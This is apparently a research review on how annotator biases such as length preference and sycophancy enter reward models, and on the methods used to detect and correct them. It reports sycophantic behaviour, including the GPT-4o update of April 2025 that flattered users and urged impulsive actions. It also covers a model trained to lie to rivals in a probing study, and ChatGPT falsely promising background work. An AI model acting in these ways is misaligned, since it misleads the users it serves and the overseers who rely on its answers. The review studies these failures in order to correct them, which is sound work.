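The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the earlier model to 2.09 in the later one, so the dataset had much of its intended effect. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81, so the bonus for eloquence was larger before the model was trained on the HH-RLHF annotators' choices. A developer who examined only the later model might blame those annotators for the bonus. The comparison cannot show whether the bonus came from the pretrained model or the earlier datasets.

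In 26% of pairs, the later model still gave the higher score to the response people had rejected. To see whether the people or the models were more likely to be wrong, Revel and colleagues compared the human choices with GPT-4 Turbo's labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Where those labels favoured one response, they matched the human choice on 86% of the pairs where both reward models agreed with it, but on only 34% of the pairs where both disagreed with it.

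Some of those human labels may well be mistakes. But all three models could share a bias from similar pretraining text, which would make their agreement weak evidence against the annotators. Many of the pairs were hard to rank, and GPT-4 Turbo's labels favoured neither response in 73% of the dataset.

To test whether features change the score, Revel and colleagues had a language model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different style. The share of pairs on which the later model agreed with the human ranking fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features they checked, only positive tone had a statistically significant effect. When a chosen response became less positive, for example, the odds that the model would switch to the rejected one rose by about 13%.

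### Tracing a behaviour to particular labels

These comparisons point to a dataset or a starting model, but a developer who wants to repair the data needs to know which labels to check. An influence function estimates how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied the method to reward models as follows:

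1. Train the reward model on all the labels.
2. Collect a small validation set of trusted comparisons that show the desired behaviour. To look for a length bias, use pairs in which the better response is short. The model's loss on this set, L, measures how far it departs from that behaviour.
3. For each training label, calculate the gradient of its loss, written ∇ℓ. This shows how the label pushes on each of the model's parameters.
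4. Estimate how far the parameters would move if that label counted slightly more. This depends on the Hessian, H, a table that describes how steeply the loss on the whole training set rises as the parameters move away from their current values.
5. Work out whether that movement would raise or lower L.

The last three steps combine into one formula:

influence of a label = −∇L × H⁻¹ × ∇ℓ

A label has positive influence if giving it more weight would make the model worse on the trusted comparisons. Developers can inspect the labels with the highest influence first.

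Suppose annotators choose the longer response 60% of the time and the reward model's only parameter is a bonus for length. Training sets the bonus to 0.41, as in the earlier calculation. The validation set is a single pair in which the shorter response is better. For a label in favor of the longer response, ∇L is 0.6, H is 0.24 and ∇ℓ is −0.4, so its influence is +1.0. A label in favor of the shorter response has an influence of −1.5.

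This model represents only length, so every choice of the longer response gets the same +1.0, even if the annotator had a good reason for it. Influence measures how much a label contributes to a behaviour, not whether the label is wrong. A real reward model represents many other properties, so it can separate some of the justified choices from the biased ones.

The reward model also has too many parameters to calculate H⁻¹ exactly, so Min and colleagues approximated it and compressed each label's gradient from about 42 million numbers to 65,000. This made the calculation about 2.5 times faster than an earlier method, but they warn that the approximation may become less accurate for larger models.

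One study tested influence scores on known errors by flipping labels in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF. It flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour the longer response and 4.17% to favour the more sycophantic one. The AUC, here the chance that a flipped label scores higher than an unflipped one, was 0.80 for length and 0.71 for sycophancy. Other methods that scored each label reached about 0.6. Sycophancy is probably harder to detect because it depends on what the user believes and whether agreement is deserved.

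Min and colleagues then applied the length test to the original labels. People reviewed the 100 labels scored as most harmful and 100 chosen at random.

| Labels reviewed | Wrong | Right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with the most harmful influence | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 chosen at random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

The scores made the search for mistakes much more efficient, but people still need to review the flagged labels, because flipping all 100 would have corrected 47 and introduced 38 new errors.

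The results also depend on the validation set. About 50 trusted comparisons were enough for accurate detection, but when Min and colleagues took them from a different dataset, the AUC fell to 0.62. Someone has to suspect a length bias before collecting pairs in which the shorter response is better.

### Do annotators prefer agreement to truth?

Researchers have blamed annotators for sycophancy more often than for any other bias. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known early evidence. The researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of HH-RLHF responses on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. A regression on these features correctly predicted 71.3% of annotators' choices in held-out data, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

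A response was more likely to win if it matched the user's beliefs, with the other features held constant. This feature was consistently among the most predictive, though not always the strongest, and no single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Annotators also favoured truthful responses. In a more direct test, Sharma and colleagues asked people to choose between a correct answer and a well-written one that confirmed the user's mistake. People tended to choose the correct answer, but not reliably.

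More recently, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a margin of about 14 percentage points in favour of agreement in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena when the user's factual claim was valid, though margins varied with the dataset and the claim. A reward model trained on many such labels could learn that agreement is good in general. It would then be sycophantic because of a chance correlation, even if none of the labels were mistaken. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train reward models on these datasets, so this remains a possibility.

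Reward models sometimes favour agreeing with a user who is wrong. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user pushed for a wrong answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. The agreeing responses got the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers sampled several responses and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy increased on those prompts and decreased on the rest. The reward determined whether sycophancy increased or decreased, but the experiment does not show how much of the reward's bias came from annotators.

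Bhattacharjee and colleagues also showed that training can produce sycophancy without any annotators. They asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony nevertheless rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, they then used an AI judge to train two copies of a small Llama model, one with these instructions and one with instructions that favoured the opposite value.

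After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. The difference had been only 0.3 percentage points at step 10, and it was in the same direction for all 20 values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had picked these values because they were likely to have this effect. When they picked 20 values at random, the direction varied. The experiment shows that careless instructions can cause sycophancy, but not how often they do.

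Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why annotators sometimes favour agreement. Annotators may like a supportive tone even when they know the user is wrong, or they may share the user's misconception. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as when users rate a chatbot's replies during their own conversations. Shapira and colleagues have not tested this conjecture.

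### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used such ratings in an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

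OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. By this account, the bias came partly from the people giving the feedback and partly from the training procedure, which gave their ratings too much weight. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that removed only the ratings.

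OpenAI also said that ChatGPT's memory of a user had worsened sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that putting a short profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models they tested, by an average of 7 percentage points. This increase required no further training, so neither new labels nor a new reward model could have caused it.

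Several tests missed the problem before release. OpenAI's standard evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. In small user trials, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from the user trials. The trials relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of judgement that had helped to train the model.

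OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to give more weight to testers' impressions and to let behaviour problems block a release. But sycophancy tests would not catch the next unexpected fault. In early 2026, OpenAI published a method for finding faults that nobody has thought to test for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how AI judges search past ChatGPT conversations for places where the user's mood worsens, then work out whether the model did something wrong. The method then groups similar faults.

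Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In one, the model promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours. In another, it answered an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet tool with code that deleted whole rows of data. More capable judges found more of the real faults and rated their severity more accurately.

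Sheahan reports that the judges sometimes found faults that users seemed to have missed. But the search starts from signs that a user has become unhappy, and sycophancy often pleases users. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. The judges might therefore never see a conversation that left the user pleased but misinformed.

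## Can inspection help when no label in the data exposes the error?

Most of the methods described so far need examples on which the intended rule and the wrong rule give different answers. To trace a length bias to particular labels, for instance, Min and colleagues needed trusted comparisons in which the shorter response was better. Developers do not always have such examples. If they discard every robot clip in which the hand might block the view, and keep only clips that annotators judged correctly, the remaining labels fit two rules equally well, rewarding grasping and rewarding whatever looks like grasping. Every label is right, so checking the labels cannot show which rule the reward model has learned.

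Developers could look for clips that separate the two rules, but these can be hard to get. All the examples of one class may come from a single source, such as one hospital, or people may be unable to judge the cases that matter. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) relays a similar concern about RLHF. If annotators see only easy questions, their approval and the behaviour developers want may predict the labels equally well but diverge when the model faces harder questions.

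### Judging a model by how it reaches its answers

Sam Marks, the first author, turned this problem into a precise task called discriminating behaviourally identical classifiers. Two classifiers are behaviourally identical on a set of inputs if they give the same answer to each one. In this task, one classifier reaches its answers in the intended way and the other does not. The investigator has to work out which would be more accurate on a wider range of inputs, without any labelled examples on which the two disagree. They may examine both models' activations and use other unlabelled text. In the hard version, they never see the inputs that would separate the classifiers, while in the relaxed version they see those inputs but not the right answers.

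People usually compare models by getting them to produce different outputs and judging which is better. They might have the models debate each other, or ask each to break its work into steps that a person can check. These methods don't help when the outputs are the same, so Marks proposes "cognition-based oversight", which means judging the process that produced the outputs. Real models seldom behave identically, but Marks uses identical outputs to represent cases where people cannot tell good outputs from bad ones.

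A recent theorem supports part of this argument. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study how to train a system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers cannot observe. In their example, a system answers questions about the weather. The developers can check its answers about temperature and rainfall against measurements, but have no record of sunshine. An honest system would report its best guess about the sunshine, while another might give whatever answer the evaluation process would mark as true. Both could earn full reward throughout training, even if all the feedback was correct.

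Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method whose feedback depends only on behaviour is guaranteed to produce the honest system. Their theorem does not establish how often training would produce the other one, and it does not rule out methods that look inside the model.

### Removing gender from a job classifier

Marks and colleagues tested one such method, SHIFT (Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could get every label right by learning either profession or gender. The test set contained equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

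They first trained a simple classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. On the test set, its answers matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and their gender 87.4% of the time. Together, these figures imply that it followed gender for about three quarters of the female professors and male nurses. SHIFT then works as follows:

1. The researchers estimate how much the classifier's loss on the training set would change if they set each of the language model's SAE features to zero. In this experiment, 67 features had a large enough effect to keep.
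2. A person reads the texts that activate each feature most, looks at which words the feature makes more likely, and decides whether it is relevant to the task. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession. Some, for example, promoted words associated with women.
3. The researchers set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. They can then retrain the classifier on the same ambiguous labels. With most of the information about gender gone, it has to rely more on profession.

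The table gives accuracy on the test set. The ideal figure for gender is 50%, because the predictions of a classifier that ignored gender would match it only by chance. The last column gives accuracy on profession for whichever of the four groups the classifier got wrong most often.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
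| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features removed, chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced labels | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The concept bottleneck also needs no balanced labels. Its classifier's only input is how closely a text relates to each of a set of concepts. The methods in the last three rows use information that SHIFT did not have. SHIFT with retraining did about as well overall as a classifier trained on balanced labels, and choosing features by a person's judgement worked at least as well as choosing them with those labels. Marks and colleagues gave up on a version of SHIFT that used individual neurons because people could interpret almost none of those neurons.

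One reader questioned whether this was the hard version of the task, because Marks and colleagues had interpreted the features using The Pile, a huge collection of general text that presumably mentions many female professors and male nurses. Marks replied that the training biographies would probably have been enough, since some features were active only on female pronouns. Those biographies could not rule out a feature that responds to "she" only when it refers to a nurse. Marks thought such a feature far-fetched here, but accepted that subtler behaviour in larger models might cause more serious problems.

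### Would deleting the pronouns have worked as well?

Other researchers later showed that the task was easier than it looked. They deleted gendered pronouns and titles from the training biographies, then trained a classifier on an early layer of the same language model. The classifier identified professions with 93.7% accuracy, and 89.2% in the worst group, about as good as SHIFT with retraining. When they used the same layer as Marks and colleagues, accuracy was 86.5%.

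They also found that ten of SHIFT's 55 features were in the model's first stage, which represents individual words before the model combines them. Removing only those ten raised accuracy to 85.6%, while removing only the other 45 raised it to 84%. An SAE that only detected particular words could therefore have produced most of the improvement. The critics concluded that such a simple dataset could not show SHIFT's value, not that the method was bad. They wanted to see it separate sycophancy from correctness in a reward model, which they had not seen anyone attempt.

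Marks agreed that the result lowered confidence that SHIFT would work on harder tasks, but thought the conceptual argument still held. Once someone has recognised the wrong rule, SHIFT can remove it without labelled examples that isolate it, and Marks knew of almost no other technique that could. But deleting words doesn't require such labels either, so this experiment gives little reason to prefer SHIFT. The choice between the two methods would matter for a property that no list of words captures, such as telling users what they want to hear. Another researcher doubted that developers would often lack examples that separate the rules if they put as much effort into collecting them as into interpreting the model.

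Marks also expects SHIFT to fail on a problem much closer to annotators' shared biases. Suppose one classifier judges whether statements are true, and another judges whether smart people believe them. The second may have a feature for "true according to smart humans", which someone reading the texts that activate it would struggle to distinguish from a feature for truth. Marks is more hopeful when the wrong rule depends on something recognisably irrelevant. For example, a model guarding a vault might predict what the security cameras will show instead of whether the contents are safe, and its reliance on features about cameras would be a warning sign.

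### Editing reward models with few labels

If developers already suspect a bias, they can create examples of it and look for the matching pattern in the reward model. Fein and colleagues call their version of this mechanistic reward shaping. To find the pattern for length, they took correct answers to maths problems and had a language model write longer versions. They averaged the reward model's final activations for the long answers, subtracted the average for the short ones and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a direction p. They then removed the part of each response's activation h that lies along p:

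h_new = h − (p · h) p

The reward model calculates its score from h_new, and none of its parameters change. For most datasets, Fein and colleagues set aside about 500 examples to find the directions. The table shows some of the results from the five reward models they tested.

| Bias | What they measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against uncertainty, average of five models | Accuracy lost when the right answer begins "I'm not entirely sure" | 22.6 points | −0.4 points |
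| Against length, AllenAI-Llama-8B | Accuracy when the right answer is long | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| For length, DeBERTa | Accuracy when the right answer is long | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| For certain positions, DeBERTa | Spread in accuracy on maths questions as the right option moves from A to D | 27.7 points | 4.3 points |
| Sycophancy, Skywork-Qwen-8B | Accepts a user's wrong suggestion | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Sycophancy, Skywork-Qwen-8B | Accepts a user's right suggestion | 57.0% | 16.8% |

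DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, favoured long answers, which made it appear to recognise right answers when they were long. When right and wrong answers were about equally long, its accuracy was no better than chance. Removing the length direction eliminated its apparent skill. The four newer models often chose a short wrong answer over a long right one, probably because their developers had curated the training data to discourage a preference for length. The same method corrected much of this bias in three of them.

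The intervention also reduced the bias against uncertainty in all five models. It reduced position bias less consistently. Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions, for example, varied with the position of the right option as much as before. When Fein and colleagues removed the length, position and uncertainty directions together, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

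Sycophancy was much harder to remove. Fein and colleagues tested it on questions that each reward model answered correctly when the user made no suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models switched to it 24% to 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement often reduced this, but it also made the models less likely to accept a useful correction. In AllenAI-Llama-8B, it increased agreement with wrong suggestions on maths questions from 76% to 89%. Sycophancy may be harder to remove because harmful and helpful agreement are hard to tell apart in the reward models' activations. A simple classifier could not cleanly separate the two in any of the models, though it could almost perfectly separate long answers from short ones in most of them.

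Fein and colleagues also could not easily correct the reward models' preferences for the writing styles of particular language models. These preferences were weak on average, but for individual language models the correlation between style and reward reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, address the problem of choosing which biases to correct on a new dataset. Their method, BiasReducer, starts with seven properties chosen in advance: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. An encoder similar to an SAE learns to detect each one from ordinary preference data and, for all but hedging, from responses rewritten to have more or less of it. BiasReducer then changes only the reward model's final layer, which multiplies the activation by a list of weights w:

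w_new = w − λ × (w · C)/(C · C) × C

Here C is the direction in which activations tend to move as the property increases, and λ controls the size of the correction. For each property, Liu and colleagues choose λ to change the scores as much as possible without losing more than a set amount of accuracy on ordinary preference data. For a new dataset, BiasReducer ranks the properties by how strongly they vary with the reward and how much each correction would alter the scores. This step needs no new preference labels, and a sample of 100 examples led to the same choice as the full dataset in 89% of trials. The preparation, however, used 66,850 labelled comparisons.

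| Test set | Original accuracy | After BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 73.9% |

These are averages over five reward models, and the gains were larger than those from two methods that retrain the reward model. But RM-Bench-Hard and Arena-StyleConflict contain only pairs in which the style favours the worse response, so a correction that went too far could still score well. On Arena-StyleConflict, where people always preferred the shorter response, BiasReducer raised accuracy only to chance.

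Liu and colleagues also used an edited reward model to train two small language models. An AI judge found them less sycophantic and less verbose than models trained with the original reward model, and rated their quality about the same or slightly higher. This is encouraging, given the trouble Fein and colleagues had, but Liu and colleagues did not separately test whether the models still accepted users' correct suggestions.

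### Does a model trained on wrong answers still represent the right ones?

Both of these methods start from a named bias. Other methods look for an internal representation of the truth that persists even when the model's answers are wrong. Christiano contrasts a model that answers truthfully with one that predicts what annotators would say. These methods would help with the second kind of model, because it may still compute the right answer as a step towards predicting the annotators' answer.

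Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for such a representation without labels. They trained a probe on a model's activations to give opposite verdicts on a statement and its negation. Across six models and ten question-answering datasets, the probe was on average 4% more accurate than the models' own answers. It stayed accurate even when prompts led the models to answer incorrectly.

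In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created a more direct test by training models to make systematic errors. Training rewarded the right answer when a prompt contained the name Alice and a particular mistake when it contained the name Bob. In Bob's addition problems, a sum counted as correct only if its first digit was one too high. When the task was to judge whether one sentence implied or contradicted another, Bob's answer depended on whether the second sentence contained a word such as "not" or "never". That rule came from a real pattern that annotators had left in a well-known dataset. Mallen and colleagues trained eight language models on each of 12 such tasks, producing 96 quirky models.

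They then trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. The training data were ambiguous in the same way as the biographies, because on Alice's prompts the right answer was also the one the model would give. A probe could therefore learn to detect either the truth or what the model was about to output. A probe that detected the output would repeat Bob's mistakes.

Probes in the middle layers usually tracked the truth. The best type recovered 89% of the gap between a probe that repeated Bob's errors and one trained on the truth. It recovered 75% when Mallen and colleagues trained it only on Alice's easiest questions and tested it on Bob's hardest. On those questions, its AUC was 0.79, compared with 0.53 for the probe that repeated Bob's errors and 0.87 for the one trained on the truth.

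Probes on later layers were less reliable and sometimes followed the model's output instead of the truth. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer where a probe's improvement over guessing was at least 95% of the best at any layer. This rule needs only labels from Alice's prompts.

Mallen and colleagues fitted the unsupervised method of Burns and colleagues to Alice's easy questions, and it recovered 54% of the gap. It recovered 15% when they fitted it to all the data, including Bob's hard questions. Its predictions seldom matched the model's output instead of the truth, but they were less accurate overall.

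Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect Bob's errors without finding the right answers. They recorded the usual pattern of probe outputs across layers on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the outputs on each new question differed from that pattern. The best version distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of 0.95, although it was built without any examples of Bob's errors. A developer could use such a detector to decide which outputs need checking.

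Quirky models may be easier to probe than a model trained by biased annotators. Mallen and colleagues trained them to answer Alice's prompts correctly, which encouraged them to keep representing the truth. If nearly all annotators share a bias, the training data may contain nothing like Alice's prompts for the questions the annotators get wrong.

### Two probes that pass the same test

*Probing the Geometry of Truth*, a 2025 study of truth directions, also found that these probes can generalise reasonably well from limited supervision. But *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that they can fail badly when the truth and the expected answer always coincide in the probes' training data.

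In Jayabahu's experiment, the prompt gives the model a secret value, either 0 or 1. Training rewards the model for reporting the true value to an ally and the opposite value to a rival. A probe trained only on conversations with allies cannot distinguish the true value from the rewarded answer, because the two always match there. In conversations with rivals they are always opposites, so the probe's AUC for one is exactly 1 minus its AUC for the other.

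A version of the language model Gemma learned to lie to rivals every time. In its final layer, a probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUC of 0.006 for identifying the truth, so it ranked the answers almost perfectly backwards. When Jayabahu also trained the probe on conversations with rivals, labelled with the true value, its AUC rose to 1.000. Someone with only the first result might have wrongly concluded that the model had stopped representing the truth. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so separating the two rules may not account for the whole improvement.

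The final layer still encoded the truth, but finding it there required the labels that are missing in the hard case. In earlier layers, the probe trained on allies reached an AUC of 1.000, which agrees with the results from quirky models. The experiment is also unusually simple, because the prompt states the secret value, so the probe may only be reading a copy of it. Jayabahu tried a version in which the model had to infer the value, but none of the tested models lied reliably.

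Another of Jayabahu's results gives a reason not to trust a probe just because it works on questions with known answers. Two probes of the same Llama model identified the truth perfectly in new conversations with allies. On the same conversations with rivals, one had an AUC of 0.986 and the other 0.080. A developer who could check only the conversations with allies would have no reason to prefer either probe.

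Researchers have also begun to probe models not built for these experiments. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses Chinese language models and tries ten instructions and every layer to find the best truth probes. Choosing probes this way requires questions whose answers the researchers already know, so it can run into the problem that Jayabahu found.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead uses training to try to bring out the model's knowledge. It trains a language model under evaluators of varying quality and tells the model how good the oversight is. Once the model is in use, it is asked to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. If the model has learned how answers should change as oversight improves, it may extend that pattern beyond any evaluator used in training. But no training example comes from the ideal evaluator, so a model that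 extends the pattern wrongly could fit the training data as well as one that extends it correctly.

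## How do annotator-error models correct labels before training?

Developers can use an annotator-error model to correct labels before training, instead of inspecting a trained model. The best-known example comes from medicine, where several doctors may record different answers from the same patient. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each doctor's error rates without knowing the true answers.

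### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

The method alternates between guessing the true labels and measuring the annotators against those guesses:

1. Guess the true label of each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and calculate each annotator's error rates.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability of each possible label for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

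Statisticians call this loop expectation–maximisation, or EM. To see how step 3 works, suppose three annotators are right 90%, 70% and 60% of the time and vote A, B and B. If the two labels are equally common, the model compares how likely these votes would be under each one:

if the true label is A: 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.108

if the true label is B: 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.042

probability of A = 0.108 / (0.108 + 0.042) = 0.72

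The model overrules the majority because the first annotator is wrong so rarely.

The model estimates the annotators' accuracies from how often they agree. Two annotators choose the same label when both are right or both are wrong, so the first and second agree on 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 66%, of items. The first and third agree on 58%, and the second and third on 54%. The only accuracies above 50% that fit all three figures are 90%, 70% and 60%. Accuracies of 10%, 30% and 40% would fit equally well, so the model has to assume that annotators are usually right.

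The table follows the loop on a very large set of items labelled by these three people.

| Pass | Estimated accuracies | Probability of A when the votes are A, B, B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85%, 81%, 73% | 33% |
| 2 | 83%, 77%, 66% | 42% |
| 6 | 83%, 74%, 61% | 51% |
| Final | 90%, 70%, 60% | 72% |

The first pass overrates the two weaker annotators because each person's own vote helps to decide the majority. Later passes correct this gradually, and Dawid and Skene called the algorithm "slow but sure".

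### Correcting one annotator's habits

The full model gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table of how often that person assigns each label to items with each true label. This lets it correct systematic errors specific to one person. If an annotator often labels true As as B but almost never labels true Bs as A, the model treats that person's A labels as strong evidence and their B labels as weak evidence.

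*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which two annotators choose one meaning of a word and a third chooses another. The meaning chosen by the majority is the true one in 20% of sentences overall, and the two annotators who chose it tend to overuse it, so the model gives that meaning a probability of only 11%.

Estimating a confusion matrix takes a lot of data because, with ten classes, each annotator has 90 separate error rates. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) warns that the full model often overfits small datasets and describes simpler versions, including one with a single accuracy per person, as in the example above. Developers also need to know who gave each label. *Whose Gold?* (2026), a study of disagreement between groups of annotators, could not use two of the four datasets it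 examined because that information had been discarded.

Passonneau and Carpenter tested the full model on 45 words, using up to 25 labels per sentence from a pool of 228 crowdworkers. For 42 of the words, about 80% or more of the sentences received a label with an estimated probability above 99%. Each final label cost $0.33, compared with $0.70 for a label from trained students.

Those probabilities depend on the model's assumptions, so they need to be interpreted with care. For example, in 19% of cases of the word "meet", a trained annotator chose the meaning "fill or meet a want or need" while the crowd's most common choice was "satisfy a condition or restriction". The next version of the dictionary no longer listed the crowd's choice as a separate meaning. The crowdworkers may have agreed because they all read an unclear distinction the same way.

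### When agreement looks like accuracy

When the model multiplied the three annotators' probabilities, it assumed that their errors were independent once the true label was fixed:

P(all votes | true label) = P(vote 1 | true label) × P(vote 2 | true label) × …

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states a related assumption, that an annotator's response depends on the item only through its true label. A bias towards longer responses violates both assumptions, because the error depends on the length of the responses as well as on which one is better, and a pair that misleads one annotator is likely to mislead the others.

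Suppose that in 80% of comparisons the two responses are about equally long, and each annotator is independently right 90% of the time. In the other 20%, the wrong response is longer and every annotator chooses it. Each annotator is therefore right 72% of the time. With three annotators, however, the annotator-error model estimates that each is 92% accurate. Without the misleading pairs it would have estimated 90%, so the shared bias raises its estimate of their accuracy. When all three choose a longer, wrong response, the model gives a 99.9% probability that they are right.

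Adding a more careful annotator does little to help. An annotator who ignores length and is right 90% of the time on every pair will disagree with the others on most of the pairs where length is misleading. The model counts those disagreements as the careful annotator's mistakes and estimates their accuracy at only about 70%.

Asking for more reviews can make the problem worse. In *JABER*, Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) consider an annotator who prefers a longer, incorrect response and reviewers who approve the choice because they share the bias. Suppose the original label has an 80% chance of being right, and reviewers are believed to approve 90% of right labels and 10% of wrong ones. Two approvals then raise the probability that the label is right to 99.7%. But if every wrong label comes from a bias that the reviewers share, they may approve 90% of wrong labels too. The approvals then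 provide no evidence, and the probability should stay at 80%.

Yang and colleagues' method estimates the probability of each combination of a right or wrong label and an active or inactive bias. These probabilities determine whether it accepts a label, requests another review, collects a fresh label or passes the item to a more reliable judge. In settings where shared bias made repeated reviews unreliable, the method reduced the expected loss from errors and checking by an average of 4.65% compared with tracking label correctness and bias separately. It requires advance knowledge of which kinds of bias to consider and how they affect reviewers.

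### Modelling dependence

Other methods estimate how judgements depend on one another. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) studies language models used as judges, which often share training data and prompts and so may make the same mistakes. Its aggregation model adds a term for each pair of judges that represents how strongly their votes depend on each other.

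In a constructed example with three judges, the first and third usually agree, while the second usually differs from them. The judges vote 0, 1 and 1. A model that assumes independence gives label 1 a probability of 97%, even with the correct error rates for every judge. Taking the dependence into account lowers the probability to 4%, because this combination of votes is about 25 times as likely when the true label is 0. Balasubramanian and colleagues also report better results than older methods on three real tasks, which involved judging relevance, toxicity and summaries.

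Modelling the dependence between sources' errors works only if something distinguishes shared bias from shared accuracy. *An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data* (2023) describes an earlier result that, without assumptions about this dependence, no method is guaranteed to do better than the most accurate single source. For instance, if every source always gives the same label, combining them adds nothing.

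*CARE* (2026) estimates hidden factors, such as verbosity, that influence all the judges. *VoirDire* (2026) objects that this relies on assumptions about the structure of the judges' scores. Instead, it changes the responses in controlled ways and measures how each judge's score shifts. This adds new evidence, similar to the counterfactual pairs that researchers use to test reward models, but someone still has to choose which property to change.

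### What expert-checked items add

Expert-checked labels can help estimate annotators' error rates when agreement between annotators is not enough. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human labels as starting points for a Dawid–Skene model of two language models that classified code comments. Such starting points are especially useful with only two sources, because the agreement between them cannot determine both error rates.

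In the length example, suppose experts check 100 random comparisons. They would find each annotator right on about 72, far below the 92 predicted by the model. This gap reveals a problem, but putting the correct accuracy into the model does not repair the labels. If the model still treats annotators' errors as independent, it calculates a 94% chance that a unanimous choice is right, when the true figure is 74%.

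The expert labels show which choices were wrong, but to find the cause, developers have to think of grouping the checked comparisons by length. They would then see that annotators were right on about 90% of the pairs with equally long responses and wrong on all 20 or so of the others. They could have experts relabel the pairs with unequal lengths or let the model estimate error rates for those pairs separately.

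### Correcting the training loss

Developers can also leave the recorded labels unchanged and correct the training loss. For this they use a noise transition matrix, which gives the probability of each recorded label for each true label across the whole dataset. The earlier example of uneven errors corresponds to this matrix:

| True class | Recorded as A | Recorded as B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% |
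| B | 30% | 70% |

In that example, an input with a 60% chance of being B had only a 46% chance of being labelled B. To correct for this, developers pass the model's prediction through the matrix before comparing it with the label, so a prediction of 60% for B becomes 46%, which matches the chance of a B label. The model can therefore fit the flawed labels while its own prediction stays at 60%. After training, developers remove the matrix and use the model's own prediction.

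The result depends on the matrix being accurate. If developers believed that annotators mislabelled only 20% of class B, the same labels would lead the model to predict 51% instead of 60%. They can estimate the matrix from expert-checked items or from annotators' confusion matrices, but the second method carries over any mistake in the Dawid–Skene model.

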